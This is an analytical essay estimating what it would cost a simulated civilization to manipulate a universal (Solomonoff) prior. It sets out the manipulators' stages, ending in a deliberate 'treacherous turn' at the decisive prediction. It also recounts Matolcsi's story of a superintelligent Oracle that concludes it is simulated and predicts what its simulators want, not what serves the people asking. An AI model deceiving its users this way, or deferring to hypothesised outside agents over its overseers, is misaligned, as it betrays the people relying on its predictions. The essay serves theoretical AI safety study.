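# What it would cost a civilization to manipulate a universal prior, and what it would gain

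## How a simulated civilization could influence someone else's predictions

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats any series of observations as a string of bits, considers every computer program that could have printed that string, and gives shorter programs more weight when predicting the next bit. The probability distribution behind the method is the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. Its defenders see it as a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, and as an ideal for machine learning. An inductor is anyone or anything that uses a universal prior to predict its observations.

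In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this ideal is open to manipulation. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may arise in some of them. A civilization there might work out that its universe is also a program in somebody's prior. It could then arrange the program's output to sway a decision based on the prediction. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restated the argument with examples and rough numbers. Michael Cohen, another AI researcher, disputes it, mainly because he thinks the inhabitants could never find out which part of their world the program prints. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 that continue the dispute. Few of these writers estimate the resources the civilization would need.

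### The universal prior, and how data change it

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the prior of a finite string $b$ as

$$\lambda(b) = \sum_{p \in D_b} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $D_b$ is the set of programs that make a fixed universal computer print a string beginning with $b$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. (If a program already does the job, the same program with idle bits on the end does not count again.) Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution. One way to picture the formula is to feed the computer coin flips instead of a program: the chance of hitting on one particular 20-bit program is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

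After the string $x$, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $\lambda(x1)/\lambda(x)$. Among programs whose output begins with $x$, this is the fraction of the total weight that belongs to those that output a 1 next.

Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. Neth compares a program that prints zeros forever with a longer one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. Let their lengths be 20 and 30 bits (invented figures), with every other program left out. Both fit the data, so they contribute $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-30}$, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. The inductor therefore gives a probability of about 99.9% to another zero and 0.1% to a one. If the eleventh bit is a one, the all-zeros program no longer fits, and the longer program gets all the weight despite its extra 10 bits.

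A program's weight is its share of the prediction after the inductor has taken the data into account. Losses of weight are easiest to count in halvings, so a bit cost of 10 means ten halvings, which reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000.

The method is attractive because its formula guarantees a limit on the inductor's total loss. If some program of $n$ bits generates the data, that program's term never leaves the sum, so the prior of the data never falls below $2^{-n}$. The inductor's total loss, measured in bits of surprise over the whole series, therefore never exceeds $n$. This loss can come at any point in the series. If the generating program is 1,000 bits long, the inductor can be confidently wrong at one crucial moment, giving the true bit a probability of only one in 1,000, and add only about 10 bits to its total loss.

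The length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth points out that in a suitably contrived language, the program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter than the program for endless zeros, so an inductor using that language would expect a one after seeing ten zeros. A universe may likewise have a short description in one language and a long one in another, which matters a good deal to a civilization choosing whose predictions to influence.

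No algorithm can compute the universal prior exactly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, extends an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to conclude that no universal prior exists, because no predictor can meet both of the computability requirements that motivated the idea. Nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, argues against Christiano that beings inside a program can run only what is computable, so they can neither use the prior themselves nor simulate anyone who does. The natural reply is to suppose that the inductor uses a computable approximation and that the civilization forecasts that approximation. This preserves Christiano's argument, but it is unclear which approximations are open to the same manipulation.

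### Short programs, long computations

A universe can be enormous and still have a short description, because a program needs only the laws and the starting conditions to compute the rest. Conway's Game of Life, the standard illustration, is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns that travel, grow without limit and carry out computations.

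Xu uses the Game of Life to estimate how long a program containing a civilization would have to be. Hobbyists who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions of the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language, and Xu estimates that the shortest contains about 4 bytes of real information. A starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square adds 8 bytes, and a rule for reading one cell at regular intervals adds perhaps 2. Xu rounds the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and widens it to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess and the weakest part of the estimate. Xu's evidence is that ten cells are enough for endless growth and twelve are enough for a self-copying pattern in a variant of the game, but neither is close to intelligence.

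Any such program has to compete with the intended model, the one the inductor hopes to find, which simulates the inductor's real surroundings and reads off its sensor. Xu compares several programs that would all predict what a certain person types next. One simulates the person and the room, another the Earth, and another the entire universe from its beginning. Simulating the entire universe may well take the shortest description, since the early universe was simpler than a furnished room, but the program must also specify where in space and time to find the typing, and that part is probably long. Another program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate this one and copy out what the person types. Although this is roundabout, the inhabitants' evolution, their science and their simulation of the typist add nothing to the program's length, because they all happen while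 it runs.

A program's running time has no effect on its weight in the universal prior. A loop that repeats $10^{100}$ times takes fewer characters to write than one that repeats 73,918,264,507,113 times, so it has the higher prior, although no physical computer could finish it. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior therefore gives high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing them. Xu's sketch of this alternative, the speed prior, also penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time, about one bit for every doubling.

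The inductor, as an idealization, runs every program for as long as necessary, but the civilization can use only the computing resources its own universe contains. A computer built inside the Game of Life, for example, needs many cells and many ticks of the clock to carry out one logical step. The inhabitants have to build the computer, and while it is forecasting events in another universe, they can't use it for anything else. Xu raises this as an objection to the argument and answers that the resources required are largely fixed, that they could give the civilization influence over many universes, and that some universes would have far more computing power than the ones they simulate. This answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but Xu gives no numbers.

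### The stages of the attempt

Most of the literature calls the inhabitants who try this "consequentialists", meaning agents with preferences about outcomes. This section uses the plainer word "manipulators". *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of a prediction they might want to influence. People build an inductor, feed it bits from a sensor, ask it to predict what a person in a sealed room will produce after a year of thought, and let the prediction guide what they do. To influence those people, the manipulators would have to take the following steps.

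1. They find targets. A target is an inductor's data stream together with the decision that depends on predicting it. The manipulators work out their own physics, ask which programming languages describe it briefly, and look for inductors that use such a language for something important. Concentrating on these cases earns them extra weight where it counts, a gain known as the anthropic update.

2. They reproduce the target's observations. Their program keeps its weight only if its output matches everything that the sensor has recorded, so they have to compute that record, presumably by simulating the inductor's world or enough of it.

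3. They gain control of an output channel, the feature of their universe that the program reads to produce its output. In the Game of Life this might be one cell, sampled at fixed intervals. Xu's example for the actual universe is a program that prints 1 or 0 each hour from the year 2100 onward, according to whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. Since the manipulators cannot observe which feature the program reads, they have to bet on those with the shortest descriptions, and they can bet on several at once.

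4. They predict accurately for as long as the decision is still to come. Rival programs drop out as the data accumulate, and the weight of the survivors grows.

5. When the decision depends on the next prediction, they deviate, and write whatever answer they want the people outside to act on. This deliberate deviation is what the literature calls the "treacherous turn".

Xu argues that the last step need not make the program longer, even though a program that predicts correctly and then stops doing so sounds more complicated than one that simply predicts correctly. No line of the program describes the switch. The program describes a universe, and the inhabitants decide to make the switch for their own reasons as that universe unfolds. This argument holds only if inhabitants are fairly likely to make that decision. If only one civilization in 1,000 would make it, the attempt carries a penalty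 of about 10 bits.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only two programs still fit the data when the decision arrives, the intended model with a prior of $2^{-1000}$ and the manipulators' program with $2^{-990}$. The manipulators then have about 99.9% of the weight, and the inductor predicts what they write. If the priors are swapped, they have about 0.1% and barely affect the prediction. Either way, if their program predicts the wrong bit, it is ruled out as soon as the sensor records the true one, so a single deviation uses up the influence they built up over the whole earlier record. In the sealed-room case, the inductor corrects itself only after the year is over, when the people outside have already acted.

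The inductor's predictions depend on what the manipulators do because the inductor's prior includes a program that simulates their universe. No signal passes between the two universes, and the manipulators never learn whether they influenced the predictions.

They therefore need a motive that does not depend on feedback. The argument assumes that at least some of them care enough about what happens in other universes to spend resources on it. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, lists this among the argument's requirements for a civilization, along with a simple universe and a lot of computing power, and suspects that caring in this way may rest on a philosophical error. Any estimate of the resources used and the gains has to assume this motive, because without it the civilization gains nothing.

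### A civilization to measure costs against

A cost means little without a budget to compare it with. Take a civilization that owns $10^{10}$ planet-sized computers, at most about one for every ten stars in the Milky Way. Let each perform $10^{42}$ operations a second, and let them all run for $10^{17}$ seconds, a little over three billion years. The budget is

$$10^{10} \times 10^{42} \times 10^{17} = 10^{69} \text{ operations.}$$

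All three factors are stipulated. Their purpose is to show what share of the civilization's computing a project would take. A project that needs $10^{63}$ operations would take a millionth of it, and one that needs $10^{71}$ would take more than the civilization has. The total scales with the number of galaxies, so a civilization with the same equipment in a million galaxies would have $10^{75}$ operations.

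The budget is so large that it also matters a lot whether the inductor ignores running time. A program that contains this civilization has to run for at least $10^{69}$ steps. The speed prior, as Xu sketches it, would penalize that running time by about 229 bits, more than the 128 bits Xu allows for the whole description of a Game of Life universe. The intended model would also get a large penalty if it simulates a universe from the beginning, so the penalty would not determine which of the two gets more weight.

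The worked example uses planets and seconds only as familiar units of scale, and the manipulators' universe need not have either. It might be a grid of cells, with far more or far less room for computing than the actual universe. A universe with $10^{100}$ operations to spare would make the same simulations trivial, and one with $10^{40}$ might make them infeasible.

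## The computing needed to reproduce the inductor's observations

The manipulators must first spend part of their budget of $10^{69}$ operations reproducing the record that the inductor already has, because their program has to match it. They never see the sensor, so they have to work out what it recorded from the laws of the inductor's universe. Precise work takes more computing, and careless work reduces their program's weight.

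### Why each unpredicted bit halves the weight

Since one wrong bit rules out a program, manipulators who are unsure about a bit can hedge only across several programs.

Suppose the laws of the manipulators' universe leave some events to chance. A program that simulates this universe is deterministic, so it reads the outcomes from extra bits at the end of its own text, and the prior contains a separate program for every possible series of outcomes. If the universe takes $n$ bits to describe without these outcomes, and the manipulators use $k$ chance events to guess $k$ bits of the record that they cannot predict, then there are $2^k$ programs of length $n+k$, each printing a different set of guesses. Together these programs start with a weight of $2^{-n}$. Only one set of guesses is right, so each unpredictable bit halves the manipulators' weight, leaving $2^{-(n+k)}$.

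They lose less weight if they know something about the bit. If a fraction $q$ of these programs prints what the sensor records, a fraction $q$ of the weight survives, which is a loss of $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. If they make 99% of the programs print one value, they lose about 0.0145 bits when that value is right and 6.6 bits when it is wrong. This follows from Bayes' rule, which *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* describes as multiplying the belief in each hypothesis by the probability it assigned to the observation, then rescaling so that the beliefs add up to one.

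*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes a passage where Christiano gives a rough picture in which the manipulators pick at random one of the places where someone uses the universal prior, then write out a sequence according to their own beliefs about the bits that will appear there. He thought this would probably involve running actual simulations.

Small prediction errors add up over a long record. Xu guesses that the data behind an important decision would carry at least a megabyte of information, or 8 million bits. If the manipulators' simulation gets each bit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, and they assign 99% probability to each predicted bit, they lose about 0.08 bits per bit on average, or about 650,000 bits in total. That is about 5,000 times the length Xu estimates for the whole Game of Life universe. If they don't hedge at all, the first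 error eliminates them.

### Only the loss relative to the intended model matters

A loss of 650,000 bits would defeat the manipulators if the intended model lost nothing, but the intended model usually loses many bits on the same record, because much of what a camera records is noise. If physical chance produces the noise, no program can predict it, however long it runs. The intended model and the manipulators' program must then both take the outcomes from extra bits of text, so those losses cancel.

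Let $\ell_M$ and $\ell_I$ be the lengths of the manipulators' program and the intended model before any such extra bits, and let $L_M$ and $L_I$ be the bits each has lost on the data so far. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{W_M}{W_I} = 2^{(\ell_I - \ell_M) - (L_M - L_I)}.$$

The first bracket is the manipulators' head start from having a shorter program, and the second is their relative loss.

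In an invented example, a record has 8 million bits, 3 million of which are noise that nobody can predict. The intended model loses 3,000,000 bits and the manipulators lose 3,000,050. The shared 3 million bits of loss don't affect the ratio of their weights, but the extra 50 cut the manipulators' relative weight by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. If the manipulators began with a prior of $2^{-990}$ and the intended model with $2^{-1000}$, the manipulators go from 10 bits ahead to 40 bits behind, with about a trillionth of the intended model's weight. If they had lost only 5 bits more than the intended model, they would still be 5 bits ahead and hold 97% of the combined weight.

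The manipulators can therefore tolerate a total relative loss about as large as their head start, however long the record is. This limit is hard to meet for a long record. A camera that produces a million bits a second records about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits in a year. To keep the relative loss below 50 bits for the whole year, the manipulators have to keep the average below about two trillionths of a bit per bit of video.

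The losses from noise cancel only if the manipulators know its statistics as well as the intended model does. Suppose a noisy bit is 1 exactly half the time and they believe the figure is 50.1%. They then lose about three millionths of a bit on each noisy bit, or some 90 million bits over the year. They can avoid most of this loss by spreading their guesses over all the possible frequencies. Doing so loses roughly half the base-2 logarithm of the number of noisy bits, or about 22 bits for one unknown frequency. They can tolerate that loss once or twice, but a real camera has many such quantities, so they would have to simulate the hardware well enough to calculate them.

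### Exact physical simulation

The surest way to avoid a relative loss is to compute everything the intended model computes, down to the particles. Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, worked out how much computing the observable universe can have done since the Big Bang. A theorem of Margolus and Levitin limits the number of elementary operations a physical system can perform each second to $2E/\pi\hbar$, where $E$ is its energy and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd multiplied the density of matter, about $10^{-27}$ kilograms per cubic metre, by the volume that light can have crossed in the age of the universe, converted the mass to energy, and applied the limit over the whole of that time. Leaving out small numerical factors, the result is

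$$\frac{\rho c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \approx \left(\frac{t}{t_P}\right)^2 \approx 10^{120} \text{ operations,}$$

where $\rho$ is the density, $c$ the speed of light, $t$ the age of the universe and $t_P$ the Planck time, about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds. The universe is roughly $10^{60}$ Planck times old, and the square of that is $10^{120}$.

Lloyd estimated that the same matter could store about $10^{90}$ bits if all of it turned into radiation, the state of greatest entropy. Gravity might raise this to $10^{120}$, but that figure depends on ideas about quantum gravity, for which no complete theory exists.

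These numbers are upper limits on what the universe can have computed. Lloyd also reads them as lower limits on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. On the second reading, the civilization in the worked example, with its $10^{69}$ operations, falls short by a factor of at least $10^{51}$. Writing down $10^{90}$ bits once would take $10^{21}$ times its operation budget. Conventional computers would probably need far more operations, since nobody knows an efficient general method for simulating quantum systems on them.

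An exact simulation of the Earth alone would still exceed the budget. For the Earth's mass, the Margolus-Levitin formula gives a limit of about $3 \times 10^{75}$ operations a second, so simulating a single second would take three million times the whole budget. This probably overstates the need, because almost all of the energy in the formula is the mass of atomic nuclei, whose internal workings never affect what a camera records. The estimate still shows that a simulation within the budget has to leave things out, and the manipulators have to know which things they can leave out without losing bits.

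### A civilization's history with approximate surroundings

The best-known estimate for a simulation that needs less computing is in Bostrom (2003), *Are you living in a computer simulation?* Bostrom argued that if advanced civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors, most people with experiences like ours are inside one. His argument requires such simulations to be feasible, so he estimated the computing one would take. He assumed 100 billion humans, 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds in a year, and $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second for a human brain, and gave the total as roughly $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations.

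Bostrom's factors multiply out to $1.5 \times 10^{34}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{37}$, about ten times as much as he states. This doesn't affect his argument, which he says can tolerate an error of several orders of magnitude, and it matters very little here. One simulation of all human mental life takes at most $10^{-33}$ of the worked civilization's budget on the published figure, and about $10^{-32}$ on the corrected one. Bostrom takes his figure of $10^{42}$ operations a second for a planet-sized computer, which the worked civilization also uses, from another author's rough estimate in an unpublished manuscript. At that speed, one such computer could simulate the whole of human history in a few millionths of a second.

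The estimate is low because it counts almost nothing except brains. Human senses take in at most about $10^8$ bits a second, which is negligible next to the computing the brain does. Bostrom leaves out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compresses distant stars to the few properties that people can observe, and fills in microscopic detail only when someone looks through a microscope. Computers are an exception. He would simulate them down to the individual logic elements, because their users can check the results. He adds in a note that simulating machines might eventually take more computing than simulating nervous systems.

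Reproducing a world that contains an inductor may also require reproducing the operations of its computers. Lloyd, deliberately erring on the high side, estimated that all human-made computers had performed about $10^{31}$ operations over the two years before he wrote. That was already within a factor of 100 of the low end of Bostrom's range for all human thought. A world advanced enough to use something like a universal prior would run far more machines. Even if they performed $10^{50}$ operations in all, reproducing all of those operations would take only $10^{-19}$ of the budget.

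The more serious problem is that Bostrom's simulators have an easier task than the manipulators. They only need to keep people inside the simulation from noticing anything odd. If someone does notice, the simulators can edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. The manipulators have to reproduce one particular history, as a sensor in another universe recorded it. With $10^{36}$ operations they could produce a history that would fool its inhabitants, but nothing in Bostrom's argument suggests that it would match the sensor's record.

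The number of bits they lose this way depends on the physics of the inductor's universe. Suppose the inductor's camera has filmed an almanac listing who won the toss before each of 1,000 cricket matches. A simulation at the level of neurons would produce a believable almanac in which about half the results are wrong, so the manipulators can only guess the results and lose 1,000 bits.

If the inductor's universe is deterministic, the intended model computes each toss from the beginning of time and loses no bits, so the manipulators' relative weight falls by a factor of $10^{301}$. If quantum chance decides every toss, the intended model loses the same 1,000 bits as the manipulators, and the manipulators' relative weight doesn't change. In an intermediate case, quantum chance decides 950 of the tosses, and the other 50 depend on fine physical detail that an exact simulation would get right.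 The manipulators then lose 50 bits relative to the intended model, and their relative weight falls by a factor of $10^{15}$, as in the earlier example.

Xu notes that if the way another universe uses the prior is very sensitive to precise historical data, the manipulators need a very precise simulation, which takes more computing. He does not estimate how sensitive it would be. I see no easy way to find out, since it would take a theory of how much small physical differences affect the kinds of events that sensors record, and how many of those differences are truly random.

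Extra runs of the same simulation don't recover the lost bits. A billion runs give a billion believable almanacs, and the manipulators have no way to tell which one is right. More computing helps only if it adds detail that improves the predictions. On the assumptions below, the civilization in the worked example could run $10^{33}$ neuron-level histories of humanity, but it could not simulate one year of real weather. Small errors in the starting data make a forecast worthless within weeks, so predicting the actual clouds outside the camera's window requires simulating the atmosphere in very fine detail. The atmosphere contains about $2 \times 10^{44}$ atoms. Suppose, in round numbers for illustration, that each atom is treated as a classical particle and needs $10^{15}$ updates a second, at 1,000 operations per update. Simulating one year would then take about $6 \times 10^{69}$ operations,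 six times the budget. On the same assumptions, simulating a city's worth of matter, $10^{12}$ kilograms, for a year would take about $3 \times 10^{63}$ operations, or three millionths of the budget.

### An inductor that simulates its own manipulators

The manipulators also have to reproduce the inductor, whose prior includes the program that contains the manipulators. If they simulate it faithfully, their simulation contains a copy of their own universe, which contains another simulation, and so on. Nostalgebraist points out that each level runs more slowly than the one above, because every universe contains galaxies and other matter unrelated to the calculation. The moment when the inductor's program reads a bit from the manipulators' universe may therefore be in their distant past by the time their simulation reaches it.

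He allows that they might get around this by using inference to jump ahead of the slow simulation. A reader replied with the example of ten experts advising a government, one of whom wants it to trust his opinion most. The expert can guess which signals the government will go by, and where the other experts are weak, without cloning the government and the other nine. The reader's argument seems stronger to me as far as the past record is concerned.

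The inductor's inner workings affect the record only through what people did with its earlier predictions. If the inductor is a good predictor, those predictions were mostly close to what happened, so the manipulators can assume this and leave the inductor's inner workings out of their computation. Forecasting how the inductor will weigh its rival programs at the decisive moment is harder, and the expert's guesses may not be good enough for that.

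### The inductor's viewpoint alone

A simulation can need even less computing if it contains only the inductor and what it observes. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, David Matolcsi (2024) bases a version of Christiano's argument on such "solipsist" simulations. In his story, humanity must either go to war with an alien civilization or give in to its demands, and asks a superintelligent Oracle which choice the human president will approve of in ten years. The Oracle reasons that short simulations of an Oracle facing a momentous question take little computing, so for every real decision of this kind there may be millions of simulated ones. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and predicts whatever it thinks the simulators would show it next.

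Matolcsi gives no figures, but Bostrom's allow a rough estimate. Suppose a person thinks for a year in a sealed room while an inductor tries to predict the result. At $10^{17}$ operations a second, simulating the person's brain for that year would take about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or $3 \times 10^{-45}$ of the budget. The person's senses take in at most about $3 \times 10^{15}$ bits in that time, which is easy to store. A superintelligent Oracle would need more computing. If it needed a billion times as much as a brain, simulating it for a year would take $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations, about the lower end of Bostrom's range for simulating all of human history.

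Under the universal prior, the number of copies doesn't matter, although the argument in Matolcsi's story depends on it. A simulation's weight depends on the length of the shortest description that picks out its output, and Matolcsi notes that one simulation in an easily described place may be enough. The manipulators can therefore skip the millions of repetitions and focus on getting one record right.

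The solipsist simulation's main weakness is accuracy. A newspaper that reaches the sensor carries traces of a whole world, and if the simulation contains no world, the simulators have to invent the news. Matolcsi describes a natural remedy while considering whether he is in a simulation as he writes alone in a small room. The simulators run the full Earth once, which supplies people's memories and characters. Whenever someone starts to think about a topic the simulators want to study, they split off many small simulations of that person alone, then end all but one and merge that one back into the main history.

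The remedy needs little extra computing. A million separate versions of the year in the sealed room add about $3 \times 10^{30}$ operations to a history that takes $10^{36}$, or three parts in a million. The remedy also suits the sealed room unusually well, since little enters the room during that year. But each branch inherits the history up to the point where it splits off, so if the neuron-level history has the wrong cricket results, every branch will have them too.

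| What the manipulators simulate | Operations | Compared with the budget of $10^{69}$ | Where they lose bits to the intended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observable universe, exactly (Lloyd) | at least $10^{120}$ | $10^{51}$ times too much | nowhere, if they have the right laws and starting conditions |
| All human mental life, with approximate surroundings (Bostrom) | $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ | at most $10^{-33}$ | on events that depend on fine physical detail |
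| One person's viewpoint for a year, from Bostrom's brain figures | $3 \times 10^{21}$ to $3 \times 10^{24}$ | at most $3 \times 10^{-45}$ | on those events, and on all news from outside unless a fuller history supplies it |

### Christiano's concession about exact history

Christiano addressed the gap between the first two rows of the table soon after his original argument, when a critic raised the objection about computing requirements that Xu also answers. He thought the manipulators' job was easy enough, but granted that the question was a little complicated and that he had not argued for his answer. He thought the hardest part was the case in which an exact historical simulation predicts significantly better than an approximate one but takes far more computing to run. He considered this harder than the search through possible universes, which also requires computing.

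In that case, he said, the actual universal prior, conditioned on real data, could be benign. The reason is that the intended model can follow every particle through $10^{120}$ operations at no cost in weight, while the manipulators have to find those operations among the resources of their own universe. If they can't, they fall back on approximations, and every event that only the exact calculation predicts costs them weight. With enough such events in the record, the intended model wins even if the manipulators started well ahead. (People who worried about manipulation might also try to make their history hard to simulate on purpose.)

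The concession applies only if two conditions hold. An exact simulation must predict at least as many extra bits as the manipulators' head start, which is doubtful in a universe where quantum chance decides most of what the approximation misses. It must also require too much computing for every civilization with a comparable head start.

Christiano himself doubted the second condition. He remarked that what counts as a large simulation depends on the largest universes in the prior, perhaps the largest 1%. If very big universes can simulate the inductor's world, and some of their inhabitants also care about small universes, it does not matter whether small universes can simulate it too. In the 50-bit example, suppose that civilizations able to spare $10^{120}$ operations or more hold 1% of the weight of all manipulators. Only these reproduce the history exactly. Counting only them reduces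 the manipulators' weight by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits, while approximating reduces the others' weight by 50 bits. The exact simulators then hold nearly all the manipulators' remaining weight, and the protection shrinks from 50 bits to about 7.

The universal prior doesn't make this implausible, because a universe with more room for computing need not have a longer description. It is uncertain how much of such a universe its inhabitants could reach and turn into computers, and whether they would care about events in a universe so much smaller than their own. The 1% is an offhand figure, and the concession would be just as strong if the true share were one in $10^{15}$.

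### An inductor that can only reason about the prior

Christiano's concession applies to an inductor that actually has the universal prior and conditions it on real data, which no physical agent can do. At most, an agent could think about the prior, estimate which kinds of program would have the most weight, and predict accordingly. Christiano pointed out that having a history that takes a lot of computing to reproduce doesn't help such an agent, because the agent can't tell whether a simulation is historically exact any better than the simulators can.

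Suppose the agent has read the almanac's 1,000 cricket results, 50 of which only an exact simulation could have predicted. Under the true universal prior, those 50 results strongly favour the intended model, which predicted them all. But the agent can't run the exact simulation, so it never learns that the model predicted them. As far as it can calculate, each of the 50 results was equally likely to go either way, whether the world is real or an imitation that takes little computing. The results therefore don't help it tell the two apart, and the manipulators keep the 50 bits they would otherwise have lost.

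To influence such an agent, the manipulators need a simulation only as accurate as the agent can check. An agent that can model individual brains may notice errors in people's behaviour, but it will accept any plausible weather. Matolcsi's Oracle cannot compare its observations with a true history at all. Matolcsi says that the Oracle needs only reasonable guesses about what is out there, perhaps with the help of a few simulations of its own. The computing needed to reproduce the observations then falls in the lower rows of the table, at most $10^{-33}$ of the budget, even if no one could compute the exact history.

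Nostalgebraist gives another reason to expect protection. People would only use a predictor that answers in reasonable time, so it would have to favour fast programs, as the speed prior does. The speed prior penalizes a program by one bit for each doubling of its running time. The intended model's exact simulation takes $10^{120}$ steps, so it would lose about 399 bits, far more than the 50 it gained from getting the history right, and an approximate model of the world would take its place. A direct neuron-level simulation of $10^{36}$ steps would lose about 120 bits, while any program that contains the civilization in the worked example would lose at least 229. The manipulators therefore start at least 109 bits behind on speed, and can make up the difference only if their universe is that much shorter to describe than Earth and its contents.

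## The research needed to find decisions worth influencing

Before the manipulators can reproduce an inductor's record, they need to know whose record it is. They cannot observe inductors in other universes, so they have to work out from mathematics and their own physics which civilizations would build one and what those civilizations would use it for.

### What the manipulators have to find out

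Some years after his original argument, Christiano described this research in a story told from inside a simulated universe. Its inhabitants live for an extremely long time and eventually discover that their physics can be described by a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that theorists use as a standard, with only 22 internal states. By then they have simulated astronomical numbers of civilizations and compared their intellectual histories, and they know that perhaps one in a million bases its universal prior on something equivalent to Turing machines. Because they see nothing natural or profound in such machines, they take the match as a clue that their world belongs to somebody's prior, although other simple structures could produce the same physics.

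The clue gives the manipulators reason to concentrate on inductors that use Turing machines. They still have to learn how the builders of these inductors define the prior, how they connect it to sensors, and which decisions they base on it. The definition determines the length of the manipulators' program, the sensor determines which bits the program must print, and the decision determines when the program should deviate from those bits and what it should print instead.

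The manipulators can get these statistics quite wrong without losing much weight. If one kind of inductor makes up 1% of those worth influencing and they estimate 0.1%, they give it a tenth of the attention they should and lose about 3.3 bits there. If their estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, they lose about 10 bits. They can lose much more in reproducing the record, where guessing 50 unknown coin tosses loses 50 bits.

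### Running universes and keeping the important inductors

Christiano's most literal version of the search is to run other universes and see what happens in them. This is rejection sampling, a way to sample from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly by drawing from an easier one and discarding most of the samples.

1. The manipulators draw a universe at random from those whose fate they care about.
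2. They run it until somebody uses an inductor for a decision, or until it is clear that nobody will. In the second case they discard it.
3. They give each inductor they find a score between 0 and 1. The score is higher if its prior favours the manipulators' universe and if they place a high value on changing the decision.
4. They keep the inductor's data stream with a probability equal to the score, and otherwise discard it.
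5. They repeat the procedure until they have kept as many streams as they want.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of inductor, with scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.001. Among 3,000 inductors, the manipulators find about 1,000 of each kind and keep about 1,000, 100 and 1, respectively. About 91% of the streams they keep come from the highest-scoring kind, although it makes up only a third of the inductors.

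The civilization then writes out a stream from the collection. If chance events in its universe determine which stream it writes, its weight in the prior is divided among the targets in proportion to how often each appears in the collection.

### The price of the search

The cost depends mainly on how many universes the manipulators discard. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* offers two guesses that help here. Between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a prior that strongly favours a given civilization, and perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important enough to attract attention. Taking the less favourable figure and counting one decision per universe, the manipulators keep one history in $10^{12}$. To collect 1,000 targets they have to run $10^{15}$ histories. At $10^{36}$ operations each, the top of Bostrom's published range for a neuron-level history of humanity, the search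 takes

$$10^{15} \times 10^{36} = 10^{51} \text{ operations,}$$

or $10^{-18}$ of the worked civilization's budget. All its computers together could do this in a tenth of a second.

The price rises in proportion as suitable inductors become rarer:

| Share of histories kept | Histories run for 1,000 targets | Operations | Compared with the budget of $10^{69}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ | $10^{15}$ | $10^{51}$ | $10^{-18}$ |
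| $10^{-18}$ | $10^{21}$ | $10^{57}$ | $10^{-12}$ |
| $10^{-24}$ | $10^{27}$ | $10^{63}$ | one millionth |
| $10^{-30}$ | $10^{33}$ | $10^{69}$ | all of it |
| $10^{-36}$ | $10^{39}$ | $10^{75}$ | a million times too much |

The first row is probably too optimistic. Xu's guesses apply to universes where somebody already uses a universal prior, but a universe drawn at random may contain no life, or intelligent life that never thinks of the idea. Bostrom's estimate also assumes that people already exist, whereas the manipulators have to run each universe until people of some kind evolve. If each history therefore took a million times as much computation, the $10^{51}$ would become $10^{57}$, which is still only $10^{-12}$ of the budget.

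Inductors may also be rare because civilizations anticipate the manipulation. Xu considers the possibility that every civilization works out that the universal prior can be manipulated and refuses to base decisions on it, which would leave nobody to influence and no reason to search. He suggests this might not happen in a universe with so much computing power that people start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone discovers it.

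Keeping one history in $10^{12}$ corresponds to an anthropic update of about 40 bits, because the manipulators take the attention they would otherwise spread over everything and concentrate it on that fraction. Each further bit doubles the number of histories they must run. On the table's figures, the update uses almost none of the budget at 40 bits and all of it at about 100.

X4vier's post *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*, which *Malign Prior Arguments* dates to June 2018, objects that the search takes a lot of computing. X4vier pointed out that the manipulators have to do much more than work out how one bit sequence continues. They have to simulate all kinds of universes to learn which ones they care about and where an inductor guides a momentous decision, and they may also have to simulate their own universe to learn what a program could read from it. X4vier thought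 they might rather use the computing for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

Christiano replied to this objection that the job was easy enough, but he gave no argument. He also admitted that an earlier short answer had considered the wrong thing, which was only the computing needed to keep pace with the inductor in real time. He accepted that the manipulators might find it hard to understand their own physics in some universes. Failure in 90% of them would hardly matter, since the manipulators as a group would lose only about 3.3 bits, though ten independent obstacles of that size would lose them 33. X4vier accepted the reply.

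The figure of $10^{51}$ supports Christiano only if a neuron-level history is accurate enough to search with, which depends on the inductor's universe. If chance decides much of what happens there, each run samples one of many possible histories. The manipulators' programs differ in their own chance events, so together they sample an enormous number of histories, which can include the real one. If the inductor's universe is deterministic, it has only one history, and an approximate run drifts away from it. The run may then contain an inductor and a momentous decision that never exist in the real universe.

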